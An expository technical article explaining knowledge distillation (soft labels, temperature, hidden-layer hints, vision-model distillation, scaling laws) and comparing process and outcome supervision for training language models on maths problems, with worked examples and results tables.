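# Teacher-student distillation, process supervision and human cognitive data in training language and vision models

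## What are distillation, process supervision and human cognitive supervision?

Distillation, process supervision and human cognitive supervision are ways of training a neural network on more than a list of correct answers. In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). In process supervision, a person or a model judges the intermediate steps of a piece of work as well as its result. Human cognitive supervision is a looser category, and the literature has no settled name for it. It covers training on measurements of how people perceive, judge or think, such as which pictures they find similar, where they look in an image, or how long they take to answer.

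Developers mostly use distillation to get a small, cheap model that behaves like a large one. They use process supervision when a correct answer reached by bad reasoning isn't good enough. Researchers use human cognitive data mainly in computer vision, to make a network organise images more as people do. These approaches overlap. A teacher model that scores every word of a student model's solution is doing something close to marking its steps, and the split votes of a hundred people on an ambiguous question have the same form as a teacher's probabilities. How similar the approaches are depends on the details of the training signal.

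### From scores to text

Take a network that sorts pictures into categories. Its last layer produces one number per category, called a logit, which can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An ordinary training label puts probability 1 on the right category and 0 on all the others, whereas a soft label gives every category some probability. The probabilities of the wrong categories carry information that an ordinary label leaves out. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the example of a picture of a BMW. A good classifier will hardly ever call it a garbage truck, but it gives "garbage truck" a far higher probability than "carrot".

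A language model applies the same softmax to a vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the output is complete. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make a passage with probability 0.36. Each token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. A complete output sampled during training is called a rollout, and the steps a model writes before its answer are called its reasoning trace.

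### Two things to do with an output

After pretraining on large amounts of text, a model does little except continue text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, as the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* illustrates. Post-training makes the model useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These stages use two basic kinds of update.

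In supervised fine-tuning, someone supplies the text the model should have written. At each position, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the supplied token, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower this loss. A token the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Most of the push to change the model therefore comes from places where the supplied text differs from what the model would have written.

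In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own output, without a target text to copy. A grader gives the output a score, called the reward, and the algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring outputs more probable and those of low-scoring outputs less probable. The grader can be a person, a program that checks a numerical answer against an answer key, or a reward model (a network trained to predict such scores). A low score alone doesn't show the model a better output.

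The two updates also differ in where the text comes from. Training is on-policy when the student learns from its own outputs and off-policy when the outputs come from another source. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for how a model chooses its next action.) *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that even a student's own outputs become off-policy as training changes the student, and that having the teacher score them again doesn't fix this.

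A well-known weakness of off-policy training is that the student practises on prefixes the teacher wrote but, in use, has to continue from its own, mistakes included. Song and Zheng recount a worst-case result from imitation learning: if the learner errs with a small probability ε per step in the expert's situations, the extra error over T steps can grow as εT², so doubling the length of the solution quadruples the possible extra error. That is an upper limit under particular assumptions, and a student that has learned to recover from its own mistakes will do much better.

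*On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses chess to explain the trade-off. Learning off-policy from a strong teacher is like watching a grandmaster, whose positions a novice rarely reaches. Reinforcement learning on results alone is like playing many games without a coach, because the player gets feedback only once per game and isn't told which move lost it. The post calls this feedback sparse, because each output gets one score, however long it is. Dense feedback comes at every token or every step.

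### Measuring the distance between two models

Distillation needs a measure of how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same options,

KL(P || Q) = Σ_i P(i) × log( P(i) / Q(i) )

KL(P || Q) is a sum over all options, in which each option contributes the logarithm of its probability under P divided by its probability under Q, weighted by its probability under P. The sum is zero only when P and Q are identical. Swapping P and Q changes the weights and therefore the result. Forward KL is KL(teacher || student), and reverse KL is KL(student || teacher).

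Suppose there are two good ways to begin a solution and one bad way. The teacher assigns a probability of 49.5% to each good opening and 1% to the bad one. One student puts almost all its probability on a single good opening, while another spreads its probability evenly over all three.

| | Good opening A | Good opening B | Bad opening | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | | |
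| Committed student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Spread-out student | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

The spread-out student is much closer to the teacher under forward KL, while the committed student is closer under reverse KL. Forward KL heavily penalizes the committed student for almost never using an opening that the teacher uses half the time. Reverse KL penalizes the spread-out student for putting a third of its probability on an opening that the teacher almost never uses. Both results are correct. Someone who needs one dependable solution will prefer the committed student, and someone who wants variety will prefer the spread-out student, even though a third of its attempts begin badly.

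The direction matters only while the student differs from the teacher. Both measures reach zero when the two match, and *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that they produce nearly the same updates close to that point. But distillation is usually used to train small students, and a small student that can't reproduce its teacher never reaches that point.

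Supervised fine-tuning can also be seen as distillation. When a student trains on a teacher's full probabilities with the standard loss, that loss equals the forward KL plus a constant that depends only on the teacher, so lowering one lowers the other. Zucchet and Linderman extend this to ordinary text by treating a written answer as a sample from an implicit teacher, the process that produced the data, which makes fine-tuning a kind of forward-KL distillation from samples. They also separate two choices that researchers often make together. A developer can let either the student or the teacher write the text and, in both cases, apply either direction of KL to each token.

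### One wrong step

A baker makes 4 trays of 6 rolls, sells 15 rolls and divides the rest equally among 3 neighbours. How many rolls does each neighbour get? There are 24 rolls, 9 remain after the sale, and each neighbour gets 3. Suppose a student model writes this instead:

- 4 × 6 = 24
- 24 − 15 = 12
- 12 ÷ 3 = 4, so each neighbour gets 4.

The subtraction is wrong. The division that follows is correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

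A developer could respond with off-policy distillation, which means having a teacher model write its own solution and fine-tuning the student on it. The student gets three good lines to imitate, with a training signal at every token, but no feedback on the line it got wrong. If the teacher's probabilities are available, the developer can use them as a soft label at each position instead of the single token the teacher wrote.

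A grader could instead compare the final 4 with the correct 3 and return "wrong". This is outcome supervision, and it needs only the answer key. In its simplest form, it makes the correct first line less probable along with the incorrect second one. Thinking Machines make the same criticism using a student model that answers "21" to an arithmetic problem. The grade shows that 21 is wrong, but not whether the mistake was in the order of operations or the arithmetic. Outcome supervision can also reward faulty reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a model's solution that reaches the correct number of face masks, 12, through a line stating that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day". A grader with only the answer key would give this solution full marks.

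In process supervision, the grader marks each line. The first line passes and the second fails, but the verdict on the third, the division, depends on the marking scheme. Uesato and colleagues had annotators identify the first major mistake, meaning a step that is incorrect or that makes the right solution unreachable unless the model undoes it. Every step from there on counted as incorrect, because the label recorded whether the solution was still sound at that point. The division fails under that rule, but it would pass if each line were marked on its own. With enough of these labels, a developer can train a process reward model (PRM) to predict them and use it to do the marking. An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained only on labels for final answers.

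On-policy distillation combines parts of these methods. The student writes its own solution, and the teacher scores each token by the probability it assigns to that token. If the student writes "24 − 15 = 12", a competent teacher gives "12" very little probability, so the penalty falls on the mistake, much as a step grader's would. But if the student then writes "12 ÷ 3 = 4", the teacher gives "4" a high probability, so the wrong final answer is barely penalized. Thinking Machines observed this in a real example, where the wrong final answer was entirely predictable from the preceding text.

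### The odd one out

Unlike the baker's problem, many of the tasks psychologists give people have no right answer. For example, a psychologist might show people pictures of a lemon, a banana and a tennis ball and ask which is the odd one out. Most people might pick the ball, because the other two are fruit. Others will pick the banana, because the other two are round. If 70 people in 100 choose the ball, 25 the banana and 5 the lemon, their votes form a distribution of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, which has the same form as a soft label from a teacher model.

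A developer can train a vision network on such votes by adjusting its representations, the lists of numbers by which the network internally encodes each image. A person who picks the ball as the odd one out has judged the lemon and the banana to be the most similar pair, so training can move their two lists closer together than either is to the ball's. This changes which images the network represents as similar, without using labels for what they depict. The votes record a person's final judgement but not the steps that led to it.

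### Where the ideas came from

Cristian Buciluǎ, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil published model compression, the direct ancestor of distillation, in 2006. They ran unlabelled data through a large, accurate ensemble (a group of models whose predictions they combined), collected its scores and trained one small network to reproduce them. Ba and Caruana report in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* that the small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters and were often just as accurate. Hinton and colleagues generalised the method in 2015 and called it "distillation". Their version divides the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax, which brings out the small probabilities. The contrast between process and outcome supervision developed separately, and people were already discussing it in blog posts and informally when Uesato and colleagues ran the first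 comprehensive comparison on a natural-language task. Using grade-school word problems, they found that the two methods differed much more in the soundness of the reasoning than in the share of correct answers.

### Four questions about a training signal

The terms developed separately, so they don't sort the methods very well. Uesato and colleagues count plain fine-tuning on complete written solutions as process-based, though most people would call it imitation. Thinking Machines describe on-policy distillation as similar to process reward modelling. It is more useful to ask, for any training signal, who produced the example, what the feedback applies to (an answer, a step, a token or a representation), how often it comes, and whether it measures correctness or resemblance to some model or person. Song and Zheng organise their survey in a partly similar way, by where supervision applies,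 what information it conveys and how the loss penalises disagreement.

| Training signal | Who produced the example | What the feedback applies to | How often it comes | What it expresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a teacher's solution | Teacher | Tokens | Every token | Resemblance to the teacher |
| Marking the final answer | Student | Answer | Once per output | Correctness |
| Marking each step | Usually the student | Steps | Every step | Correctness |
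| On-policy distillation | Student | Tokens | Every token | Resemblance to the teacher |
| Odd-one-out votes | An image collection | Representations | Once per set of three images | Resemblance to people |

Step marking and on-policy distillation are similar in this table except in the last column. Both give dense feedback, usually on the student's own text. But a step grader is supposed to fail a false step even if every strong model would have written it, whereas a teacher's probabilities measure only what the teacher would have written. The two signals mostly agree when the teacher is reliably right, but they can disagree when the teacher is wrong or has to continue from a mistake it would never have made. Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can mislead the student after an erroneous prefix, such as "24 − 15 = 12" in the baker's problem.

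## What does a student learn from a teacher's soft outputs?

A teacher's probabilities for the wrong answers can show a student which categories resemble each other and which examples are borderline. This information is hard to learn from because a well-trained teacher puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 that a network gives a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. For a 2 in different handwriting, the numbers might be reversed. The ratio shows which of the two digits each 2 looks more like, but both probabilities are so close to zero that they hardly affect the loss.

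### Temperature

Their remedy is the temperature, T, which divides every logit:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and higher values of T flatten the distribution. Suppose a teacher is given a photograph of a dog and produces logits of 5 for "dog", 3 for "wolf" and −2 for "car".

| | Dog | Wolf | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher at T = 1 | 0.880 | 0.119 | 0.001 |
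| Teacher at T = 4 | 0.562 | 0.341 | 0.098 |

The ordinary label assigns zero to both "wolf" and "car". At temperature 4, the soft label gives "wolf" a much higher probability than "car", which reflects this dog's closer resemblance to a wolf. A photograph of a poodle would have the same ordinary label but probably a much lower probability for "wolf", so the soft label also contains information about the individual picture.

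Temperature changes how strongly the small probabilities affect training, but it doesn't add any information, since anyone who knows T can calculate one row of probabilities from the other. The softened numbers are only for training, so 0.098 doesn't mean that the teacher gives the photograph a one-in-ten chance of showing a car. The finished student runs at temperature 1.

### The combined loss

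If the correct labels are available, Hinton and colleagues train on both kinds of target. With w as the weight on the soft part, the loss is

L = w × T² × H(p, q) + (1 − w) × H(y, q′)

Here p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T, y is the ordinary label, and q′ is the student's probabilities at temperature 1. H(a, b) = −Σ a_i log b_i is the cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. They generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the ordinary labels than on the soft ones. A small student can't match its teacher exactly, and the ordinary labels push its errors towards the correct answer.

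The factor T² keeps the two parts of the loss in balance. Training changes each student logit in proportion to the gradient of the loss, which for the soft part is (q_i − p_i) / T before multiplying by T². Raising T shrinks this gradient directly, and it also flattens both distributions, which shrinks q_i − p_i by another factor of about T. Together, these effects shrink the gradient by a factor of about T², which is 16 at temperature 4 and 400 at temperature 20. Without the correction, changing the temperature would also change the weight on the soft labels.

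Temperature affects how strongly training corrects a student's errors. Suppose a student matches the teacher's dog and wolf logits but gives "car" a logit of −6 instead of −2. At temperature 1, the gradient on the car logit is about 0.0008 in size, so training barely corrects the error. At temperature 4, with the T² factor, it is about 0.24, or 300 times larger.

At very high temperatures, the gradient approaches (z_i − v_i) / (N T²), where z_i and v_i are the student's and teacher's logits, each set shifted to average zero, and N is the number of categories. Multiplying by T² makes the gradient proportional to the difference between the logits. Matching logits directly, as Caruana's group had done, is therefore the high-temperature limit of distillation.

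A high temperature can hurt a small student, though. It makes the student copy the teacher's very negative logits, which may be mostly noise because the teacher's own training hardly constrains them. In tests on handwritten digits, students with at least 300 units in each hidden layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, but students with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4. Hinton and colleagues took this as a sign that a student too small to learn everything from the teacher does better when it ignores the very negative logits.

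### A digit the student never saw

Their digit teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units each. They trained it with strong regularisation (measures against memorising the training set) and on images shifted by up to two pixels. It made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A smaller network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors when trained on labels without regularisation, and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's soft labels at temperature 20. The smaller network never saw shifted images, but it seems to have picked up some of what the teacher learned from them.

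They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of these errors occurred because the student's bias for "3", which sets how readily it gives that answer in general, was far too low. After they raised the bias by 3.5, the student made 109 errors and got 98.6% of the threes right. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits. However, they chose 3.5 to give the best result on the test set, which required knowing the answers. When the student trained only on 7s and 8s, it got 47.3% of the test images wrong, or 13.2% after a similar correction.

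Their speech experiments were closer to practical use. A network with about 85 million parameters, trained on some 2,000 hours of speech, classified 58.9% of short audio frames correctly. Averaging the predictions of ten such networks raised this to 61.1%, and a single student distilled from the ten reached 60.8%, keeping more than 80% of the gain. With 3% of the data, training on ordinary labels gave 44.5%, while training on soft labels gave 57.0%. This shows how much a teacher can pass on through a small share of the data. But the teacher was itself trained on all the data, so the result doesn't show that a developer can do without the rest.

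Softness alone may explain some of the drop from 146 errors to 74, since the comparison network had no regularisation. *Label smoothing*, a common regularisation technique, moves a little probability from the correct answer to all the others equally. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) treats it as distillation from a teacher that gives uniform probabilities whatever the input. The missing-digit result is harder to explain this way, because such a teacher gives "3" the same probability for every image, so a student couldn't learn from it what a 3 looks like. Researchers still disagree about why distillation works in general.

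### Matching hidden layers

A teacher can also supply training targets from inside the network. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, wanted to train students that were thinner than their teachers but had more layers, which made them hard to train. They took the output of one of the teacher's hidden layers, which they called a *hint*, and trained one of the student's hidden layers to predict it. The student's layer usually produces fewer numbers than the teacher's, so they added a small extra network, the regressor, to convert one to the other. The loss is half the squared distance between them:

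L = ½ × || u(x) − r(v(x)) ||²

For an image x, u(x) is the teacher's hint, v(x) is the output of the student's chosen layer and r is the regressor. Training first uses the hint loss to train the student up to the chosen layer, then uses the usual combination of soft and ordinary labels to train the whole student network.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a 19-layer student with 2.5 million parameters reached 91.6% accuracy, while its five-layer teacher with 9 million parameters reached 90.2%. The student's extra depth probably explains much of its advantage, so comparing different ways of training the same student is a fairer test of hints. On handwritten digits, one small network had an error rate of 1.9% when trained with ordinary labels, 0.65% with soft labels, and 0.51% with soft labels and hints.

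Later methods train the student on other signals from the teacher. In attention transfer, introduced by Zagoruyko and Komodakis, the student learns to match maps of where in an image the teacher's layers respond most strongly. These maps are computed from the network's activations, not from where people look. DeiT, by Touvron and colleagues, trains a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. A vision transformer normally has one extra token, the class token, which gathers information from all the patches and is trained on the correct label. DeiT adds a second, the distillation token, which works the same way but is trained to match the teacher's prediction. The best-performing version of DeiT used only the teacher's top answer as that target, so soft probabilities aren't always the better choice.

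### Is a hidden layer a step?

Matching a hidden layer supervises something between input and answer, so it is process supervision in a loose sense, but it doesn't involve judging reasoning steps. A grader can mark a line such as "24 − 15 = 12" wrong without consulting any other model, but the numbers in a hidden layer aren't a claim that anyone could mark. The hint loss measures only how well they predict the teacher's numbers, so a student can score perfectly by copying a layer that leads the teacher to a wrong answer.

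The student doesn't have to follow the teacher's intermediate steps either. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Romero and colleagues matched the student's eleventh layer to the teacher's second, so the student could learn its own way of computing in eleven layers what the teacher computed in two. The second stage dropped the hint loss, so training could change that layer again. Romero and colleagues describe the benefit as a better starting point for training and a form of regularisation.

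### How current vision models are distilled

Most large vision models are now general-purpose encoders. They turn an image into representations that other programs use for classification, depth estimation or outlining objects, and many learn without labels. The DINO family uses a teacher and a student from the start. *Self-Supervised Learning of Phenotypic Representations from Cell Images with Weak Labels* (2022) describes the original method, in which the student receives large and small crops of an image and the teacher receives only large ones. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, using the same cross-entropy as Hinton's soft loss. The teacher is a running average of the student's past parameters, so no larger model is involved. *Growing to See* (2026) follows the public DINOv3 recipe and sets the student's temperature to 0.1, which sharpens the probabilities instead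 of softening them as in Hinton's method.

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) at Meta train a model of 6.7 billion parameters this way and then distil it into smaller ones. They keep the training objective but replace the running average with the finished large model, whose parameters stay fixed. One pass through the large model takes about 300 times as much computation as a pass through the smallest vision transformer, so they train several students at once and run the teacher only once on each batch of images.

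Siméoni and colleagues tested how well a simple linear classifier could label every pixel of a scene from each frozen network's representations. On the ADE20k benchmark, the teacher scores 55.9. A student with 300 million parameters scores 54.9, one with 86 million scores 51.8, and one with 21 million scores 47.0. Their claim that distillation causes "little or no loss of quality" fits the larger students but not the smallest, which loses about nine points.

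A student can have a different architecture from its teacher. The team also distilled the model into ConvNeXts, convolutional networks that have no class token. The smallest scored 42.7 on ADE20k, against 24.8 for a network of the same design trained on labelled images. The two networks also differed in training data, so distillation may not explain the whole gap.

Other developers combine several teachers. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) describes a student distilled from DINOv3, SigLIP2 (trained on images with captions) and SAM3 (trained to outline objects). Each teacher has its own format for representations. *RADIO1D* (2026) explains that this family of models uses a small adaptor network for each teacher to convert the student's representations into that teacher's format, much like the FitNets regressor. Training minimises a weighted sum of the mismatches. C-RADIOv4-H scores 55.2 on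 ADE20k, close to DINOv3's 55.9, with far fewer parameters. Adding SAM3 didn't improve the benchmark scores, but it lets the student replace the image encoder inside SAM3. Adding another teacher later usually means using the old ones again, which *GRAFT* (2026) tries to avoid.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, found that the most accurate teacher does not always produce the most accurate student. They trained a small image classifier, ResNet18, on the ImageNet collection of photographs with a series of teachers from the same family. The number in each model's name is how many layers it has.

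| Teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error | Student's error if distillation stops early |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.24% | |
| ResNet18 | 30.24% | 30.57% | 29.01% |
| ResNet34 | 26.70% | 30.79% | 29.16% |
| ResNet50 | 23.85% | 30.95% | 29.35% |

Students with better teachers did worse, and with standard distillation every student did worse than one trained without a teacher, though the differences between the students were small. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, where Cho and Hariharan ran each experiment five times, many students benefited from a teacher, but their accuracy rose and then fell as teacher size increased.

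The researchers' preferred explanation is a *capacity gap*, meaning that the large teacher has learned a function the small student can't represent, so the student copies it badly. On CIFAR-10 test images, one small student disagreed with its teacher 6.3% of the time when the teacher was modest in size and 7.0% when it was the largest. This is consistent with a capacity gap, although disagreement on the training images hardly changed. Another possible explanation is that a very accurate teacher is overconfident, so its soft labels carry little more information than ordinary ones. A higher temperature should then help, but standard distillation did no better at temperature 20.

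Two remedies worked. The first was to stop distilling partway through and finish training on ordinary labels alone, which gave the last column of the table. All these students beat the one trained without a teacher, though the smallest teacher still produced the best student. The second was to stop training the teacher early. A ResNet50 stopped after 35 passes through the data had an error of 27.0%, three points worse than the fully trained one, but its student's error fell from 29.35% to 29.05%. *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?* (2019) reports a similar result on another dataset, where a teacher trained for 80 passes produced a better student than teachers trained for 40 or for 120 or more. A plausible reason, given in *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks* (2020), is that networks learn the broad outlines of a function before its fine detail, so a teacher stopped early offers a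 simpler function to copy.

Evidence is mixed on a third idea, which is to distill the large teacher into a medium-sized model and then distill that model into the student. Cho and Hariharan tried this on CIFAR-10 and got a student error of 8.0%, the same as distilling directly from the large teacher, while distilling from the medium teacher alone gave 7.6%. But *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) presents an intermediate model as the missing step in distilling several vision teachers into a small student. Its intermediate model is large and merges the teachers before distillation into the small student. Cho and Hariharan studied a different problem, so both findings may well be right.

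### When distillation is worth the cost

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the same questions in language models. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens and fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss on ordinary text:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

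L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and teacher, and L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training. N_S is the student's number of parameters and D_S is the number of tokens it is distilled on. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The formula sets the student's loss equal to the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. A bigger student or more data reduces the penalty, while a better teacher (a lower L_T) increases it. Improving the teacher therefore helps the student only until the penalty starts to grow faster than the teacher's loss falls, after which the student gets worse.

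The formula doesn't include the teacher's size, so a small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly produce equally good students if their losses are equal. Busbridge and colleagues therefore describe the capacity gap as a gap in ability to learn, and a difference in size is only one example of it.

Whether distillation is better than ordinary training depends on which compute the developer counts. Distillation uses compute to train the student, to run the teacher on every token the student sees and, if no teacher exists yet, to train one. If all of this counts and the aim is a single student, ordinary training is always better. Distillation is better only when a teacher already exists or will have other uses, and when the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary training matches distillation even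 if the teacher's compute is not counted. With unlimited data, only the student's size limits ordinary training, and distillation reaches the same result only with the best possible choice of teacher.

DINOv3 is the favourable case because Meta's large model was useful in its own right and was used to train many students. These rules come from pretraining on English web text, with success measured by loss, and may not carry over to fine-tuning or to training on a teacher's written reasoning. The team also found that temperature 1 worked best, possibly because many words can plausibly come next in ordinary text, so a language model's probabilities are already fairly soft.

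### Better reasoning, weaker recall

A low average loss can hide gains in one ability and losses in another. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) looked for such trade-offs in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which a model continues to predict the next token on a smaller, better collection of text. Their students were OLMo-2 models with 1 billion parameters, and the teachers were post-trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. One set of students started from random parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. The other started from a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and received 60 billion more. Both sets used the same mixture of text, so the data can't explain a difference between them. The loss combined ordinary next-token prediction with forward or reverse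 KL, in varying proportions.

For students trained from scratch, a moderate amount of forward-KL distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall. In mid-training, it improved reasoning, but no version of distillation matched ordinary training on recall. The table shows average scores after mid-training with the 7-billion-parameter teacher. In the two KL rows, distillation and ordinary prediction have equal weight.

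| Training method | Reasoning | Factual recall | Multiple-choice knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 26.1 | 30.3 | 41.3 |
| Forward KL | 36.1 | 29.0 | 47.0 |
| Reverse KL | 38.8 | 28.5 | 47.7 |
| Switch Distillation | 44.7 | 29.3 | 49.3 |

The drop in scores is small compared with the gain, and it occurs only on questions where the model has to produce the fact itself. Scores rose on multiple-choice questions about the same sort of knowledge. All methods used the same number of tokens, but distillation also needed extra computation to run the teacher. The 13-billion-parameter teacher generally produced weaker students than the 7-billion-parameter one, which He and colleagues connect to the capacity gap.

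They attribute the loss of recall to the teacher's entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is low when the teacher puts most of its probability on one token and high when it spreads probability over many. Their teachers had lower entropy on mathematics and instructions than on general web text, and low entropy was a good sign that the teacher's top choice was correct. Students learned the low-entropy facts first. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the lowest-entropy fifth but only 5% of those in the highest. The facts left to learn in mid-training are therefore mostly ones on which the teacher's predictions are unreliable.

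That slows learning because it weakens the push towards the correct token. In ordinary training, this push is 1 − q, where q is the student's probability for the token. With forward KL mixed in at equal weight, it is ½(1 − q) + ½(p − q), where p is the teacher's probability for the same token. If the student gives the right name a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98 in ordinary training. With distillation, it is 0.93 if the teacher gives the name 0.9, but only about 0.5 if the teacher gives it 0.05. When He and colleagues measured this effect in their models, distillation roughly halved the push on the highest-entropy facts.

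The proposed fix, Switch Distillation, also tests the explanation. It applies reverse KL only to the 20% of tokens on which the teacher's entropy is lowest and uses ordinary prediction for the rest. It gave the best reasoning scores and recovered part of the lost recall. Choosing the 20% at random instead lowered reasoning by 6.5 points and recall by 0.8, so the choice of tokens matters, at least for reasoning. After every model received the same post-training, the Switch Distillation student averaged 28.2 on recall, compared with 27.5 for the ordinarily trained student, and kept a 12-point lead in reasoning. The main experiments all use 1-billion-parameter students from one model family, though a smaller test with another family, SmolLM2, showed the same trade-off.

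## What does process supervision reward, and does it work better than rewarding answers?

To reward correct steps, someone has to decide what counts as correct, and a reward model has to learn to apply that standard to solutions that nobody has labeled.

### What the two reward models predict

An outcome reward model (ORM) and a process reward model (PRM) can be the same language model trained on different labels. In the version Uesato and colleagues used, both read a problem and a solution and give a probability of "correct" after each step. The ORM's label for every step is whether the final answer was right. The PRM's label is whether the solution was still sound at that step. The baker's problem, with its faulty subtraction, gets these labels:

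| Step | Label for training an ORM | Label for training a PRM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24 | Incorrect | Correct |
| 24 − 15 = 12 | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 12 ÷ 3 = 4 | Incorrect | Incorrect |

The face-mask solution reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Its ORM labels are all "correct", but its PRM labels change to "incorrect" at the faulty line.

When an outcome reward model (ORM) is trained, a correct line such as "4 × 6 = 24" is labeled incorrect if the solution ends in a wrong answer, but the same line also appears in solutions that reach the right answer. If 60 of 100 solutions that start with this line reach the right answer, the best prediction after the line is 0.6. An ORM's score partway through a solution therefore predicts whether the final answer will be right, which depends on how good the model writing the rest is. A process reward model (PRM) instead estimates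 whether the work so far is right, regardless of which model finishes the solution.

A PRM produces one score per step, but choosing between solutions takes a single number. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiply the scores. Four steps scored 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90 give

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.90 ≈ 0.34

while four steps at 0.90 give about 0.66. One doubtful step drags the whole solution down, as it should, since a single error can ruin a proof. An average would hide it, giving 0.81 for the first solution and 0.90 for the second. The drawback of multiplying is that it penalises length. Five steps at 0.97 come to 0.86, but twenty come to 0.54. Taking the lowest step score avoids this, and in Lightman and colleagues' tests it made almost no difference: 77.6% of problems solved, against 78.2% with the product. The choice matters far more once a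 model trains on the scores.

### Similar answers, sounder reasoning

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran their comparison on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a 70-billion-parameter language model. They measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of the 1,319 test problems that the model gets wrong. Reasoning error, which they call trace error, is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains a wrong step. They estimated it by having people mark 200 correctly answered problems per model. It excludes wrong answers because those can be found with an answer key.

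The most outcome-based model started from a prompt with five worked examples and wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers fine-tuned it on the solutions that reached the right answer, then repeated the cycle. The most process-based model learned from complete human-written solutions. In the tests, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

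| Training | Chosen by | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human-written solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
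| Human-written solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Without a reward model, outcome and process supervision produce nearly equal final-answer error rates, at 23.5% and 22.3% respectively. That is a good result for outcome supervision, because its labels take only a few tokens per question, while a written solution takes hundreds. Reasoning error rates differ much more. In Uesato and colleagues' main comparison, they are 12.4% for the best model trained directly on final answers and 3.8% for the best process-based method.

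However, a model that learned from human-written solutions and was then trained on final answers had a reasoning error of 3.7%, as low as any model trained on step scores. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from whether the model ever saw good solutions, and little from marking steps. The estimates are rough, and the 12.4% could be anywhere from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to find an error. The 3.8% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 7.1%.

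Surprisingly, the ORM agreed more often with human step labels (85%) than with the labels it was trained on (77%). This is probably because recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer and comparing it, so a network trained to predict the final result learns to check the steps instead. This would also explain why training the five-example model on ORM scores, instead of directly on final answers, reduced its reasoning error from 12.4% to 5.5% without any human step labels.

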